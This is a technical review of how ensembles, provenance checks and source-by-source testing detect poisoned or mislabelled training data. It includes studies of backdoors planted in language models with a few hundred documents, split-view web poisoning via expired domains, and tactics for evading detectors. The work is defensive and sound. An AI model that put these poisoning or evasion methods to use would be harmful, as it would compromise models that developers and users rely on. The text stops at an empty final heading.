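# Ensemble-based detection of anomalous or poisoned training data: methods, limits and evidence

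## What poisoned training data is and what a detector must find

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker can affect how the finished model behaves without access to it, by getting altered samples into the training set. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) describe a cruder case in which extremists tried to corrupt Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels labelled "Jewish baby strollers".

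Training data also go wrong without an attacker. Clerks mistype labels, scanners break, and some genuine cases look like nothing else in the set. One way to search for bad samples of every sort is to train an ensemble, which is a group of models for the same task, usually trained on different parts of the data, and compare the predictions of its members. The members may disagree with a sample's recorded label or with one another. Either kind of disagreement can indicate a bad sample, but much of the difficulty of detection comes from not knowing why the sample is bad.

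### How a few samples change a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia". Its developer supplies $N$ samples, each an input $x_i$ with a recorded label $y_i$, and an algorithm looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average error small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. The algorithm takes a small batch of samples, computes the loss, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times without checking whether the labels are correct.

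In an invented example, a research group trains a chest X-ray classifier on one million images, 20,000 from each of 50 hospitals. Someone at one hospital alters 250 images before the hospital sends them. All 250 show pneumonia, but each now has a small bright square in a lower corner and the label "normal". The poisoned images make up 0.025% of the whole training set and 1.25% of that hospital's images.

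In the average above they have almost no weight. Had the attacker only changed the labels on 250 ordinary pneumonia films, the many correctly labelled pneumonia films would have pulled the parameters back. The square changes this. It occurs in no clean image, so no clean sample contradicts the rule "square means normal", and the algorithm can lower the loss on all 250 poisoned images by adopting that rule at next to no cost on the other 999,750. The finished classifier then reads ordinary films correctly and calls any film with the square normal. (Whether 250 images would really be enough is an empirical matter. The example assumes it.)

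### Poisoned, mislabelled and rare samples

A poisoned sample is one that somebody has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. A mislabelled sample has the wrong label because of an honest mistake. A rare sample is correct but unlike the others, such as a chest X-ray of a patient whose heart is on the right side. The term "anomalous sample" covers all three, as well as samples produced by faulty equipment. A poisoned X-ray differs from a mislabelled one in the intent behind it, which the image file does not record.

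Suppose a detector examines three films from the hospital in the example: a pneumonia that a radiologist mistakenly recorded as normal, a healthy chest with the heart on the right, and a pneumonia with the square and the label "normal". The detector uses held-out predictions, which come from ensemble members that were not trained on the sample. A member trained on the other 49 hospitals has not been trained on films with the square, so it will probably predict pneumonia for the first and third films, contradicting both recorded labels. It may predict anything for the second. An oddity score could easily put all three at the top of the list, and it would not distinguish the radiologist's mistake from the attack. To separate them, an investigator needs more information, such as that 250 films share a mark, or that they all passed through one workstation on one weekend. The workstation and date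 are part of provenance, the record of where a sample came from, who handled it and how it changed on the way.

Detection can fail even at the easier task of telling errors from rare, correct samples. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) trained a model on one part of the data, then on a second part, and recorded how soon the model forgot each sample from the first. The model forgot mislabelled samples quickly, which makes forgetting time a useful signal. But when the mislabelled samples came from rare subgroups of a synthetic data set, their forgetting time moved close to that of rare, correct samples. The model's predictions for them mostly did not flip, because the second part contained too few similar samples to teach it the opposite label. This failure occurred on synthetic data and involved mislabelling, not an attack, but any method that relies on other samples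 to contradict a bad one has little evidence to use where similar samples are scarce.

Poisoned samples that look normal are a worse problem for a defender than clean samples that look unusual. NIST explains that methods for cleaning a training set rely on the observation that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones. An attacker can try to make poisoned samples resemble regular ones.

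### What the attacker wants, and what happens to the label

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything, which NIST calls availability poisoning and Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate poisoning. The simplest method is to flip labels at random, but this may require changing a large percentage of the training set. It also tends to be easy to notice, because the damage usually shows in ordinary measures of accuracy. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by comparing language models trained with and without poisoned data. The loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the data, though they used larger shares than studies of hidden attacks do.

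A targeted attack aims at one or a few chosen cases. For example, an attacker might want a classifier to read one particular patient's X-ray as normal and not care about the others, so accuracy on a test set of other patients may not change.

In a backdoor attack, as in the X-ray example, the model behaves as the attacker wishes whenever an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. An owner who tests the classifier on clean films finds nothing wrong. Because backdoors and targeted attacks may not show up in overall accuracy, a defender has reason to examine the training samples themselves.

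How easily such an examination can reveal the poison depends largely on the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the recorded label is wrong. For example, the film shows pneumonia and has the square in its corner, but it is labeled "normal". A radiologist who opened the file would see the error, and a held-out prediction may also differ from the label.

In a clean-label attack, the label on the poisoned sample looks correct to a person who checks it. For example, an attacker can take a film of a healthy chest labelled "normal" and add faint noise, computed with his own model, that makes it hard for a classifier to recognise the film as normal by the usual signs. He then adds the square. The square is now the easiest clue to the label, so the model learns to rely on it. A radiologist still sees a healthy chest and agrees with the label. An ensemble member trained on the other hospitals' data may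 well predict "normal" too, in which case there is no conflict between its prediction and the label to detect.

Clean-label poison can also serve a targeted attack. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe the standard method, feature collision, which solves

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the film the attacker wants misread, $x_b$ is an ordinary film from the class the attacker wants it assigned to, and $f$ turns an image into the list of numbers that represents it inside a trained network. The first term pulls the poison $x_p$ towards the target in that internal representation. The second keeps it looking like the ordinary film, and $\beta$ sets the balance. If the poisons fill the region around the target, the classifier learns to label that region "normal" and so misreads the target.

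Usage of the term "clean-label" varies. NIST defines a clean-label attacker as one who controls the samples but not their labels, such as someone who submits malicious files to a service that labels them with its own antivirus tools. This does not guarantee that the samples look right. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-ran several published "clean-label" attacks on image classifiers and found visible damage in some of the images, including a cat that had become unrecognisable. The attacks were also fragile. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in a reconstruction of its original test, but 51% once the victim's training included standard data augmentation (random flipping and cropping of images). A related attack fell from 88% to about 19%. A detector's score against such attacks depends a good deal on which version the testers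 used.

### How few samples suffice

The number 250 in the X-ray example comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study of language models by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each one began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended in several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text somewhat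 and ran each configuration three times, training 72 models in total.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model, but 250 did at every model size, with perplexity rising by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest. These results suggest that success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text.

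"Near-constant" describes the runs with 500 documents better than those with 250. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240 at 250 documents, while the two largest ended with rises of 400 to 500. But the charts give no evidence that more clean data protects a model. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), where a hundredfold increase in clean samples made little difference to a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers.

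The researchers acknowledge that they tried only a narrow set of backdoors. They did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code, which earlier work found harder to plant than gibberish output.

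*SilentCall* (2026) gives some support to that last doubt. It planted a different kind of backdoor, a hidden call to a software tool, in a language model with 4 billion parameters. Across 161 runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the training set. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. This was so even though 750 examples made up 49% of the training set at the smallest amount of clean data. The figure of 250 is therefore for one simple behaviour, and the number differs for other behaviours.

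Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the poisoned percentage is a poor measure of attacks on image classifiers too, because at a fixed percentage the success rate still depends strongly on the size of the data set. Their result does not show that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned images. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives a trade-off between the poisoned fraction $\pi$ and the strength $\alpha$ of the trigger, which is roughly how visible it is. In a simple model that cannot adapt its internal features to the data, a successful attack needs $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$, so with a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times stronger. When the model learns its own features, as modern networks do, the requirement drops to $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$, and the trigger must be only about three times stronger. In both cases, accuracy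 on clean inputs does not change to first order in $\pi$. These theorems cover an idealised model with two classes, but tests on three standard sets of small images showed that attackers have the same advantage against networks that learn features.

This evidence is reason enough to design for the possibility that 250 poisoned films among a million would plant a backdoor in a chest X-ray classifier, but it doesn't establish that they would. The claim that 100 to 500 samples compromise medical systems needs separate evidence.

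### Three jobs for an ensemble

Discussions of ensembles and poisoning often run together three jobs that happen at different times.

In detection, the defender uses the ensemble's members to screen the training samples before the final model exists, and removes or inspects those that look wrong. NIST credits Cretu and colleagues with the first such procedure for unlabeled data, a majority vote among models trained on subsets of network traffic. Later work on network intrusion used the variance of the members' predictions, which measures their disagreement without using recorded labels.

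An ensemble can also limit the effect of poisoned data at prediction time without detecting it. If each of 50 members trains on films from a different hospital, the 250 altered films reach only one member, and the other 49 can outvote it on a new patient's film. But this method doesn't identify the altered films, so they stay in the archive for the next project that uses it.

The remaining job is to monitor a system already in service. NIST describes a commercial ensemble that detects phishing pages and passes uncertain inputs to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers identified 100 that attackers had manipulated, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring an image. Those attackers were trying to evade a finished model and had not touched its training data. This kind of monitoring will miss a backdoor that every member has learned, because all of them will agree that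 the film with the square is normal.

### Scoring a detector

A detector's detection rate is the share of poisoned samples that it flags. If it flags 200 of the 250 altered films, the rate is 80%. The detection rate is a poor measure on its own, because a detector that flags every sample scores 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that the detector flags, and for the X-ray set a rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 clean films. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, so it determines how many clean files a reviewer has to open for each poisoned one. Precision can be very low even when the false-positive rate is low, because so few of the films are poisoned. In this example, only about 2% of the flagged films would be poisoned.

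A detector can be useful without catching every poisoned sample. In the language-model experiments, 250 documents planted the backdoor and 100 did not, so a filter that removed 150 of the 250 might have been enough. This inference rests on only two data points and would need testing before being applied to X-rays.

Each of these rates also applies only to the attack used to measure it. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs the poison to evade it, may do far better than the attacks in the original test. This has already happened with evasion attacks, in which the attacker manipulates inputs to a trained model. NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who designed attacks against 13 existing defences and got past all of them.

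## Checking where the data came from

A defender can start by checking the data's provenance, before training any model. An integrity check establishes whether a file has changed since an earlier time and who vouched for it then. A source-based test groups samples by origin and measures how each group affects a model. The integrity check comes first, because grouping samples by origin is of little use if an attacker can forge the origin records.

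### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one pixel of an X-ray gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file.

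Suppose a hospital computes the hash $H(x)$ of a film $x$ as soon as the scanner produces it. A research group later receives a film $x'$ and computes $H(x')$. If the hashes match, the group has the film that the hospital hashed. If they differ, the file has changed, but the group can't tell from the hashes whether someone saved it in another format or painted a white square in the corner.

A hash does not protect against someone who can replace both the film and the hash, so the hospital also needs a digital signature. It keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It computes the signature from the private key and the film's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from that hash with that private key. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, confirms that the public key belongs to the hospital. A valid signature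 shows that somebody with access to the hospital's private key approved exactly this file, but not that the diagnosis in it is correct.

Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, apply these tools to a whole machine-learning project. Their system, VAMP, adapts an earlier one for authenticating news images and video. It relies on manifests. A manifest is a small signed record that contains a description of a file and one or more hashes of its contents. The procedure runs as follows:

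1. The creator of a dataset publishes a signed manifest for the training data and their labels.
2. The suppliers of the training software do the same for their code and packages.
3. The model's developer checks every signature, recomputes the hashes, and trains the model only if they all match.
4. The developer signs a manifest for the finished model, with pointers back to the manifests of the data and software that went into it.
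5. A user checks the model's manifest before using the model.

The software check matters because altered training code can introduce a vulnerability even when the data are clean. The check on the finished model detects changes made to its parameters after training. The pointers let a user trace a model back to its data, including the data behind any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned. If a hospital discovers that its films from one weekend are bad, developers can also use the pointers to find the models trained on them.

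VAMP also records each manifest, or its hash, in a ledger that preserves the order of publication. A signature alone is weak evidence of when somebody signed, because its date comes from a local clock that an attacker may have set.

Stokes and colleagues built VAMP as a web service but report no trial of it against a poisoning attack. Its guarantees depend on the host computers, the ledger, the certificate authorities and the hash algorithms all being secure, which they assume. Their title uses the word "preventing", but their conclusion says more narrowly that VAMP mitigates "one class of data poisoning attacks", those in which a publisher can sign the data before anyone tampers with them. They contrast this with statistical detectors, which produce false positives and false negatives. The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors, because checking a hash shows only whether a file has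 changed, which is easier to determine.

### Web images that change after a dataset lists them

Many of the largest image datasets, such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M, are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. The picture at an address may have changed since the maintainer looked at it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, use the term split-view poisoning for attacks that exploit such changes. An attacker can carry out such an attack without breaking into anything, by buying a domain name that expired when its owner stopped paying for it. The attacker then chooses which pictures later users download from that domain.

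Carlini and colleagues looked up the price of the expired domains in ten datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but domains hosting 0.1% of COYO-700M's images were already on sale for less than $1,000 in total on the day it was released, because its makers had spent almost a year collecting it.

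This kind of attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains, so the researchers checked whether people were still downloading the datasets. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every request, and counted the visitors whose requests looked like a download of the whole dataset. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

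They also simulated the attack on their own computers. They replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M (0.00025% of the set) and left the captions alone, since a domain buyer cannot change those. The attack made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A variant meant to make an image-safety filter reject a harmless picture succeeded more than 90% of the time.

To see whether anyone had done this for real, the researchers searched for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed. In Conceptual Captions 3M, an older dataset, they found one, owned by a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M. This search was itself a provenance check, and it required no judgement about what a poisoned image looks like.

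Their remedy is for the maintainer to publish a SHA-256 hash beside each address, so that the download program can discard any picture that no longer matches. This blocks split-view poisoning completely if the maintainer is honest and computed the hashes before the attack, but it also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes. Websites often re-encode, crop and resize their pictures, and any of these edits changes the hash. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more data, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

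Maintainers had only partly adopted hashes by the time the paper was revised. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, now came with SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers had also added an option to verify hashes to the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they received. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Published hashes also don't help if nobody checks them. Two older sets of face images had included hashes for years, but among the six most popular download scripts for each set, only one could verify them.

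Data that was already poisoned when the maintainer computed its hash will also pass a hash check. For example, many developers train language models on Wikipedia's official snapshots, which keep whatever text an article contained when it was copied, even if a volunteer removes that text minutes later. The English articles are copied in a fixed order on the 1st and 20th of each month, so an attacker can predict when a given article will be copied, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot. They expected Wikipedia's limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. Delaying each snapshot is a better defence here than hashing. They estimate that Wikipedia would catch about 90% of malicious edits if it held each snapshot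 for a day and applied its trusted moderators' corrections, compared with 50% if it held the snapshot for five minutes.

US security agencies now recommend checks of this sort. In May 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and international partners issued joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, it covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, and sets out ten broad steps for handling data. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) lists digital signatures on trusted revisions, provenance tracking and secure infrastructure among its main recommendations. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encourages federal agencies, defence contractors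 and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. These are recommendations, not evidence of how much poisoned data the measures would stop.

### Testing the data one source at a time

A film with a valid signature from the right hospital may still be poisoned. The next step is to measure what the data do to a model. Researchers working on email spam filters devised a simple way to do this, called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI). It needs a trusted set $T$ of samples known to be good. The defender trains one model on a base set $B$ and another on $B$ plus the candidate sample $z$, and computes

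$$\Delta(z) = \mathrm{acc}_T(B) - \mathrm{acc}_T(B \cup \{z\})$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_T$ is the accuracy on $T$ of a model trained on the set in brackets. If adding $z$ lowers the accuracy by more than a chosen amount, the defender rejects it.

For a million X-rays, this means training at least a million models. A single film also affects a large model so little that ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide the effect.

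Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, apply the same idea to whole groups of samples. They assume that an attacker controls some but not all of the sources and cannot forge the provenance records. The defender picks one field in those records, such as the device, user account or software version, and groups samples that have the same value. For each group, the defender trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that group. If the model without the group does better on the trusted set, the defender permanently removes the group before testing the next. Testing 50 hospitals this way takes at most about 100 models, and 20,000 films together have a far more visible effect than one.

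In an invented example, four hospitals each supply 1,000 films. The trusted set is 500 films whose diagnoses a panel of radiologists has confirmed. Somebody at hospital C has relabelled a third of its pneumonia films as normal.

| Hospital tested | Training data | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Change on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 88.0% | 87.2% | −0.8 points |
| B | A, B, C, D | 88.0% | 88.2% | +0.2 points |
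| C | A, B, C, D | 88.0% | 93.0% | +5.0 points |
| D | A, B, D | 93.0% | 92.4% | −0.6 points |

Removing C's data raises accuracy a great deal, so that data is discarded and the test of D uses what remains. Hospital B is honest, but accuracy is 0.2 points higher without its films. That difference is one film out of 500, yet the rule as stated would discard all of B's films.

A follow-up by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2018), *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, deals with this by calibration. To measure how removing honest data normally affects accuracy, the defender repeatedly takes a group's worth of samples from the trusted set, trains models with and without them, and records the change. In the experiments, the researchers flagged a source if removing it improved accuracy by more than the average of these changes plus one standard deviation. If that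 average in the example were −0.4 points and the standard deviation 0.7, the threshold would be +0.3 points, and B would stay. The threshold is still loose, because if the changes followed a bell curve, it would flag about 16% of honest sources, or roughly eight hospitals in 50.

### Doing without a trusted set

A defender who has no trusted data can split each group at random, using half for training and half for evaluation. The evaluation half then contains poison too, so the defender must remove a source's samples from both the training and evaluation data when testing that source.

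Baracaldo and colleagues show why with a small simulation. They generated 200 honest points on a line, with the true boundary between the two classes at 0, and added 30 poisoned points from one source. A model trained on everything put the boundary at 2.84, and training without the poisoned points moved it to −0.20. Yet accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the source's remaining points in the evaluation data had the wrong labels, which the better model's predictions didn't match. Once the researchers removed those points too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93% and the source stood out. This requires provenance records, which link a source's samples in one half of the data to its samples in the other.

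Two sources can still cooperate to defeat the test. In a simulation from the 2018 follow-up, source A inserted points that shifted the boundary to 4.54, and source B inserted points at 2.5, between the true boundary and the shifted one. Removing A moved the boundary back, so B's points counted as errors and accuracy fell from 89% to 78%. This made A look honest. The test did catch B, and the follow-up suggests re-checking every source after each detection. In the worst case, the number of training runs then grows with the square of the number of sources, rather than in proportion to it.

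### How well it worked

Both papers tested the method on simulated networks of devices, using support vector machines, which are classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The compromised devices sent only poisoned data, and all the others sent only clean data.

One set of experiments in the 2017 paper used artificial data with two features and an attack that flips a sample's label and moves its features towards the other class. With ten honest devices and 200 poisoned points from two dishonest ones, the attack lowered accuracy by about 20%. Testing by source began to help once the trusted set had 120 points, and with 280 its accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on clean data. RONI did poorly at every trusted set size, even in an improved version with a calibrated threshold.

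The other set used images of handwritten digits, 4s and 0s, and an attack that adjusts each poisoned image step by step to increase the classifier's errors. Testing by source was close to perfect with 150 trusted images, but the training set had only 120 images, 20 of them poisoned. A defender with 150 trusted images might do just as well by training only on those, and Baracaldo and colleagues did not include that comparison.

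The results also depended on how many samples each device supplied. These are average accuracies from the artificial data, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Samples per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Testing by source | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 30% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.5% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
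| 50 | 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| 70 | 30% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 72.8% | 93.0% |

Testing by source helped most when the attack was severe. With 50 samples per device and one device in ten compromised, the model performed worse with it than with no defence. The likely cause is false positives, each of which discards everything an honest device supplied. This is worrying for the X-ray archive, where one hospital in 50 is compromised and a false positive discards 20,000 films.

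The calibrated version did better in the 2018 experiments. With 300 trusted points and ten devices, it improved the final model even when seven of the devices were compromised. In a test on the handwritten digits without trusted data, it helped only when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, and at 25% it did no better than having no defense.

### How an attacker gets past these checks

Someone with authority to sign the data can poison them before signing. If a technician adds the squares and the false labels before the hospital computes its hashes, all 250 films pass every integrity check. Stokes and colleagues list insiders among the possible attackers, but VAMP can only detect changes made after the data are signed.

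An attacker may not have to tamper with any files. Baracaldo and colleagues describe a regulator that trains a model on readings from air sensors around factories. Each sensor signs its readings with a key that nobody can copy. A factory manager releases a harmful chemical right beside a sensor on days when he expects clean air, so that the model fails to associate the chemical with pollution. Every reading is genuine and correctly signed. The signatures still help afterwards, because they identify the sensors whose data the regulator should discard.

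Testing by source has a different weakness, because an attacker can spread the poisoned data across many sources. Suppose the 250 altered films come from all 50 hospitals, five from each. Removing any one hospital leaves 245 altered films in the training data, so the models with and without that hospital will probably both learn the backdoor. The same tactic undermines an ensemble whose members each train on a different hospital's films.

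Grouping the films by another field in their records may bring the poisoned ones back together. If the poison entered through a faulty update to the scanner software, grouping by software version would put the affected films in the same group. For web images, the date a domain last changed owners may be more useful than its name, since one buyer can own hundreds of domains. But the defender has to guess which field matters, and each new grouping requires another round of training. With medical records, privacy law may also keep the defender from seeing the necessary details.

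Honest sources can also fail the test. If one of the 50 is a children's hospital and the trusted films all show adults, removing the children's films might slightly improve accuracy on adults. The defender would then discard the only films of children he has, even though they are good data.

Backdoors are the hardest case for this method. Suppose that hospital C in the four-hospital example had labelled its films honestly, except for a dozen pneumonia films with the white square and the label "normal". None of the trusted films has a square, so the backdoor would not affect accuracy on them. C's other 988 films are good, and removing them would probably make the model slightly worse, so the test would keep C.

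The 2017 paper assumes an attacker who wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. Neither paper includes an experiment with a backdoor. Baracaldo and colleagues point out that a defender can use any other performance measure instead of accuracy. For a backdoor, the right measure would be how often the model misreads films that carry the trigger, but the defender does not know the trigger.

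## Training an ensemble whose members do not share the poison

Poisoned training films carry both the trigger and a false label, whereas the trusted films used in testing by source carry no trigger. A defender can therefore examine the training films themselves by comparing each recorded label with the predictions of models that have not learned the backdoor. Such models are difficult to obtain when nobody knows which films are poisoned.

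### Held-out voting

An ensemble member's prediction is useful for checking a sample's label only if the member was not trained on that sample or on others poisoned in the same way. A large network can memorise a sample's wrong label and reproduce it, or learn the same false rule from the other poisoned samples. For example, a model trained on 249 of the 250 altered X-rays has probably learned that the square means "normal", so it will predict "normal" for the 250th and agree with the false label even though that X-ray was held out of training.

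If a model is trained on the whole dataset, including the poison, its loss can make poisoned samples look like the best ones in the set. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, reports that models generally learn poisoned samples more easily than clean ones, so most poisoned samples end training with a low loss. The paper therefore trains one model to have an especially strong backdoor and treats the samples with the lowest loss as suspects. But some clean samples have an equally low loss, so no fixed cut-off separates the two groups exactly.

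*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) formally states the property that held-out voting depends on. A model trained on clean data must do better than guessing on other clean data, and no better than guessing on poisoned data. This assumption is reasonable for dirty-label backdoors but not for clean-label poison, because a model trained on clean data will often predict the label recorded for a clean-label poisoned example.

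The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Split the training set into $K$ parts, either at random or by using provenance records.
2. Train one member on each part.
3. For each sample, collect the predictions of the $K-1$ members that trained on the other parts.
4. Record a vote of 1 for each prediction that differs from the recorded label and 0 for each that matches it.
5. Average the votes to get the sample's score.

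If $f_k$ is the member trained on part $k$, and sample $i$ is in part $k(i)$, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq k(i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f_k(x_i) \neq y_i\big]$$

The term in the sum equals 1 when a member's prediction differs from the recorded label, so $s_i$ is the share of held-out members that predict a different label. If 44 of 49 held-out members predict pneumonia for a film labelled "normal", its score is 44/49, or about 0.90.

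Cross-validation reverses step 2 by training each member on all the parts except one and using it to predict the samples in the remaining part. The members train on more data and are usually more accurate, but each sample gets only one prediction per learning algorithm. With a random split, the member making that prediction has trained on most of the other poisoned samples.

### Finding honest mistakes with different algorithms

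In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) used cross-validation to look for accidental labelling mistakes. They split the training data into four parts and trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear machine on each combination of three parts. A decision tree sorts samples through a series of tests on their features. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training sample. A linear machine computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the largest sum.

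The three classifiers then predicted the labels in the part left out. If at least two contradicted a recorded label, Brodley and Friedl removed the sample, and they trained a final classifier on what remained. They also tried removing only the samples that all three contradicted, which discards less good data but misses more mistakes. They used different algorithms because they assumed that labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the model. Under that assumption, all three classifiers should contradict a wrong label, but only the decision tree should contradict a correct label on a sample that suits decision trees badly.

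They tested this on five datasets that people find hard to label: land cover seen from satellites, credit applications, patches of outdoor scenes, patches of country roads, and the severity of bush fires in Australia. The datasets had between 690 and 3,833 samples. For most datasets, experts named the classes that people were likely to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland, and the researchers switched labels at random between those classes. They did not change the test labels.

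These results are for the land-cover data, with the two-out-of-three rule and a nearest-neighbour final classifier. The data were not poisoned, so the detection rate, false-positive rate and precision refer to switched labels. The detection rate and precision are calculated from the published counts.

| Chance of a switch in the confusable classes | Labels switched overall | Accuracy unfiltered | Accuracy filtered | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
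|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 84.2% | 87.3% | 95% | 16% | 18% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 91% | 17% | 28% |
| 20% | 14.2% | 76.5% | 85.0% | 82% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 21.7% | 71.9% | 80.2% | 72% | 26% | 43% |
| 40% | 29.4% | 67.3% | 75.0% | 63% | 29% | 48% |

Filtering clearly improved the final classifier, although it also discarded a lot of good data. In the first row, it removed 569 samples, of which 101 had switched labels. Some of the other 468 may have been mislabeled in the original data, but there was no way to count them.

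Brodley and Friedl summarise their results as a significant improvement at noise levels up to 30%, but the effect varied by dataset. Accuracy stayed near its original level with up to 20% noise on all five datasets, but with up to 30% only on the two sets of image patches. On the credit data, filtering stopped helping at 30%.

The fire data show that filtering can remove most of a rare class. Before any corruption, the training set had about 2,480 days without fire and 970 with one. The filter removed all but about 50 of the fire days. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the weather measurements could not predict severity, or that the severity labels were too subjective. Filtering still improved the measured accuracy, so a defender who looked only at accuracy would have judged it a success. Accuracy rose because about 70% of the test days had no fire and the final classifier had become biased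 towards predicting none.

The experiments also show that different algorithms don't make independent mistakes. In the first row of the table, the nearest-neighbour classifier by itself contradicted 18% of the unswitched labels. If all three classifiers had that error rate and erred independently, they would jointly contradict $0.18^3$, or about 0.6%, but they jointly contradicted 6%. Errors in the original labels may explain part of the gap, but the classifiers also trained on the same samples, some of which were probably hard for all three to classify.

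That overlap is a bigger problem when an attacker has poisoned the data. If a defender ran this four-part procedure on the X-ray archive, each classifier would train on about 188 of the 250 altered films. Using three algorithms doesn't help if all three learn to link the square to the wrong label. The method relies on bad labels being scattered mistakes, but the bad labels in a backdoor all reinforce the same association.

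Brodley and Friedl also checked whether a voting ensemble could tolerate the bad labels, but in their tests removing the bad samples worked better. On the land-cover data with 20% noise, a vote of the three classifiers trained on unfiltered data scored 80.1%, while nearest neighbour alone scored 85.0% on filtered data. At 30% noise, voting scored 75.9% without filtering and 82.0% with it.

### Time slices of network traffic

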